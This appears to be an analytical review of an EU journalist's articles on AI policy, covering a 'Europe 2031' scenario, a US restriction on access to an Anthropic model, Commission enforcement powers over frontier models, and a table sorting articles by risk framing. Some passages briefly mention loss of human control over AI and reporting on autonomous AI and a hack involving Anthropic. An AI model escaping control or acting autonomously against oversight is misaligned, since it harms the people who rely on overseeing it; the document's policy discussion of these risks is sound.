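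The introduction under the headline goes further and says that "all agree" on the divide. Verdi clearly agrees with little of it, if any. The phrase "cultural, not technical" also seems inconsistent with a plot about missing gigawatts. Culture may explain why Europe failed to build the data centres, but by 2031 the shortage is physical. The article is about a misunderstanding between Brussels and Silicon Valley, but none of the five people it quotes works for the Commission or an AI company. A Commission official would have been the obvious person to ask whether the fictional official is realistic.

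Schaefer also thinks events had overtaken the scenario. Two days after its release, he reports, the US government told Anthropic, an American AI company, to keep its latest Fable model from anyone who was not a US citizen or was based outside the country. Europe 2031 did not have Europe losing access to frontier models until 2029. But the United States lifted the restriction on 1 July, five days after the article appeared. Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the order to 12 June, so it lasted less than three weeks. The order also applied to the whole world outside the United States. The episode is good evidence that Washington can cut off access at short notice, but much weaker evidence for the scenario's timetable.

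### Policing frontier AI

The next article by Schaefer on the subject that The Parliament Magazine lists, dated 31 July 2026, was about the Commission's new "sweeping powers" over the largest AI models. According to its introduction, the real test is whether the Commission is "willing, and equipped, to use them". Developers of general-purpose models had faced obligations since August 2025. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, for Tech Policy Press, that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could investigate these developers, order changes and impose fines.

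These rules are the part of the Act that most directly addresses fears of catastrophe. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, developers of the most capable models should assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Uuk's "bright spot" was therefore a safety measure, but the June feature didn't make that clear.

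Other outlets also covered the behaviour of AI systems in their reports on the same news. Soares put autonomous AI in her headline, and McNeil (2026), writing for the Associated Press on the same day as Schaefer, connected the start of enforcement with a hack involving Anthropic. The magazine's headline and introduction are about the institution and whether it is able to do its job, which suits readers who work in or around the EU institutions. Headlines are weak evidence, though, and Schaefer may well have discussed the same incidents later in the article.

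### Three ways of describing the danger

People who write about AI risk often mean one of three things: harm to people's rights, a loss of competitiveness or sovereignty, or AI that causes a catastrophe or escapes control. The ten articles fit these categories unevenly.

| Date | Subject | Main danger | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | Migration safeguards in the AI Act | High-risk systems exempt from the rules | Rights |
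| 9 March 2023 | AI in energy production | Too little data for AI to be useful | Competitiveness |
| 14 March 2023 | Tests of human oversight | People following bad advice from algorithms | Rights |
| 30 September 2024 | Microchip supply chains | Europe falling behind | Competitiveness |
| 2 October 2024 | Sexual deepfakes | Abuse of women in politics | Rights |
| 4 October 2024 | AI's energy use | Missed climate targets | None of the three |
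| 11 October 2024 | Dutch algorithm scandal | Discrimination in public services | Rights |
| 26 June 2026 | Europe 2031 | Dependence on the United States | Sovereignty |
| 28 July 2026 | Iceland as an "AI powerhouse" | None stated | Competitiveness |
| 31 July 2026 | Powers over frontier models | A Commission unable or unwilling to act | Unclear |

Four of the seven articles from 2023 and 2024 are about rights, but none of the three from 2026 are. The magazine's interests may have changed, since European politics as a whole moved towards competitiveness in those years. The difference could also be an accident of which months the listings cover.

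Competitiveness and sovereignty should probably be separate categories. American-owned data centres in Europe might make European companies more competitive while leaving the continent just as dependent on Washington. This is roughly what Meyers and Juijn disagree about, and treating the two issues as one makes their disagreement hard to understand.

Judging by the headlines and introductions, none of the ten articles is mainly about catastrophe. The topic is most apparent in Uuk's remarks and in the article on the Commission's powers. Yet catastrophic risk is where the law is now furthest along. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on the largest models since August 2026, while the high-risk duties that would apply to a system for deciding asylum claims or childcare benefits have been put off until December 2027.
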